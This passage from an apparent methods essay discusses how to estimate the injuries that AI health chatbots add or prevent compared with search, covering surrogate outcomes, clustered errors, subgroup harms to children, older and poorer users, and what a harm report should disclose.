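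The simulation treats the inputs as unrelated, but they are often related. If the test scenarios are unusually tricky, or the participants unusually careless, unsafe acts will be more common with both the assistant and search. When the two rates rise and fall together by equal amounts, the standard deviation drops from 85 to about 55. This is a good reason to take both rates from one randomised trial instead of combining a chatbot study from one country with a search study from another.

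A simulation cannot correct for input ranges that are too narrow. Experts tend to be overconfident about quantities they have never seen measured, including several of the inputs here. It helps to ask them for the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess, and to publish the model so that others can enter their own ranges.

### When a surrogate misleads

Injuries are too rare to measure in most experiments, so researchers count a surrogate outcome, such as an unsafe choice in a test. Surrogates have misled doctors before. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart-attack patients because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

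An assistant could improve a surrogate without reducing injuries if the unsafe acts that remain are more dangerous. In the first version of the example, its users commit 20,000 unsafe acts instead of 31,500, a drop of more than a third. But suppose the assistant mostly prevents small mistakes, such as eating yogurt well past its date, and does little about bad wiring. If 1.6% of the remaining acts cause an injury instead of 1%, there are 320 injuries with the assistant and 315 without it.

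Differences in severity can also reverse the result. If 5% of the 200 injuries with the assistant need hospital treatment, but only 2% of the 315 without it, there are 10 hospital cases with the assistant and about 6 without it. This could happen if a reassuring answer led people to wait too long before getting help.

The trial by Bean and colleagues shows how an estimate can go wrong even before it reaches injuries. Given the full text of each medical scenario, GPT-4o chose the right next step 65% of the time and Llama 3 did so 49% of the time. Both groups of users scored within about two percentage points of people who had no assigned chatbot, although a developer could reasonably have expected GPT-4o's users to do much better. The researchers would also have concluded that chatbots made people worse off if they had measured only whether people named relevant conditions, and not what they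 decided to do.

The best way to validate a surrogate is to collect many trials that measured both it and the real outcome, and check whether trials with a larger effect on one also show a larger effect on the other. No such collection exists for accidents, and the injuries are too rare for researchers to create one. Researchers can instead test the links they can measure, by checking whether audit scores predict written choices, whether written choices predict behaviour in a staged kitchen, and whether experts rate the unsafe acts of chatbot users as more dangerous than those of search users. The last check takes little extra work, because experts only have to grade acts that an experiment has already recorded.

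### One error, many users

An assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a question, so its errors may occur in large clusters, while a wrong forum reply misleads only the people who read that thread.

Two assistants could each cause an average of 200 injuries a year in very different ways. The first makes scattered mistakes, and its yearly total is nearly always between about 170 and 230. The second causes no injuries in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a faulty update causes 2,000. The model above gives the same result for both. Poison centres and hospitals would find the second much harder to cope with, and an analyst who studied it for one year would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

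One fault in an assistant can reach many people, so the simulation should draw faults once for each version of the assistant, not separately for each question. The report can then estimate injuries in a bad year as well as in an average one. The simulation should handle search engines the same way, since one faulty AI summary can also reach many people.

Shared errors have the advantage that a sudden cluster of similar injuries is easier to notice than the same number spread over a year, and a developer can correct an answer for everybody at once. How many people get hurt depends on how quickly somebody tells the developer, so the time from the first known injury to the correction is worth recording.

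### Children and others whom the average hides

The 40 million weekly messages about somebody else's health suggest that many questions concern people in the user's care. However, the usage data contain little information about children. OpenAI's published sample covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so it excludes teenagers who ask for themselves. Rijo's breakdown by age gives the user's age, even when the question is about a toddler who swallowed something.

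The average over all questions can look good even when children are harmed. Suppose that 100,000 of the million questions in the first version of the example concern a child.

| Questions about | Number | Injuries with the assistant | Injuries without it | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900,000 | 140 | 275 | −135 |
| Children | 100,000 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 200 | 315 | −115 |

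This pattern is plausible for poisonings. A mistake with medicine is more dangerous for a small body, and many parents would otherwise have called a poison centre, a better source than most adults use for themselves. The 135 injuries prevented among adults do not make the 20 extra injuries among children acceptable, particularly if the developer could avoid them by having the assistant refer these questions to a poison centre.

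The share of consumer ChatGPT requests sent by people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9% in July 2024 to 2.7% in September 2026. In the Pew survey, 17% of this age group used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of adults under 30. Many older people take several medicines, so a wrong answer about a missed dose may hurt them more. An estimate based on today's mostly younger users could understate the harm as more older people ask chatbots about their health.

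Poorer people may have worse alternatives to chatbots. Among recent users in the West Health survey who earned less than $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. If the alternative is no advice, even a mediocre assistant may prevent injuries. But a person who cannot afford a doctor may wait longer to seek care after an accident, which would make bad advice more harmful. The net effect could be good or bad, so analysts should estimate it separately for poorer users.

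Yun and Bickmore found that people who viewed AI more favourably were slightly less likely to check the health information they found online and slightly more likely to follow it (both correlations were about 0.13). Still, enthusiasts probably ask more questions than other people, so an estimate should weight people by how often they ask.

Estimates for small groups will be imprecise. When there is too little data to estimate the harm to children separately, an analyst should say so and show how large that harm could be, instead of assuming that the average applies to them.

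### What a report must state

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and see which parts of it are guesses. A report of marginal harm therefore needs to state:

1. The hazards, countries and dates it covers, and whether it counts messages, hazards or people.
2. The version of the assistant, and whether it could search the web or remember earlier chats.
3. The comparison sources, whether search included AI summaries, and the date of the baseline.
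4. The share of people who would have used each source, acted without advice or not acted, and how the analyst found out.
5. The origin of every other input, marked as measured for this hazard, borrowed from another field, judged by experts or assumed.
6. The number of injuries with the assistant and without it, as well as the difference between them.
7. A range for the difference, the chance that it is above zero, and the inputs that affect it most.
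8. Serious injuries separately from minor ones, and the evidence that any surrogate outcome predicts injury.
9. Results for children and other groups at higher risk, or a statement that the data are too thin.
10. The harms left out, such as induced acts from harmless questions, or delays at poison lines caused by unnecessary calls.
11. Who paid for the work, and which changes to the assistant or to search engines would make the estimate out of date.

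For the invented simulation, the headline could read: "Per million hazard questions, we estimate 110 to 290 injuries with the assistant, which is between 190 fewer and 90 more than without it. There is a 30% chance that the assistant adds injuries. We assume that unsafe acts are equally dangerous with and without the assistant, and we leave out risky ideas that arise from other questions."
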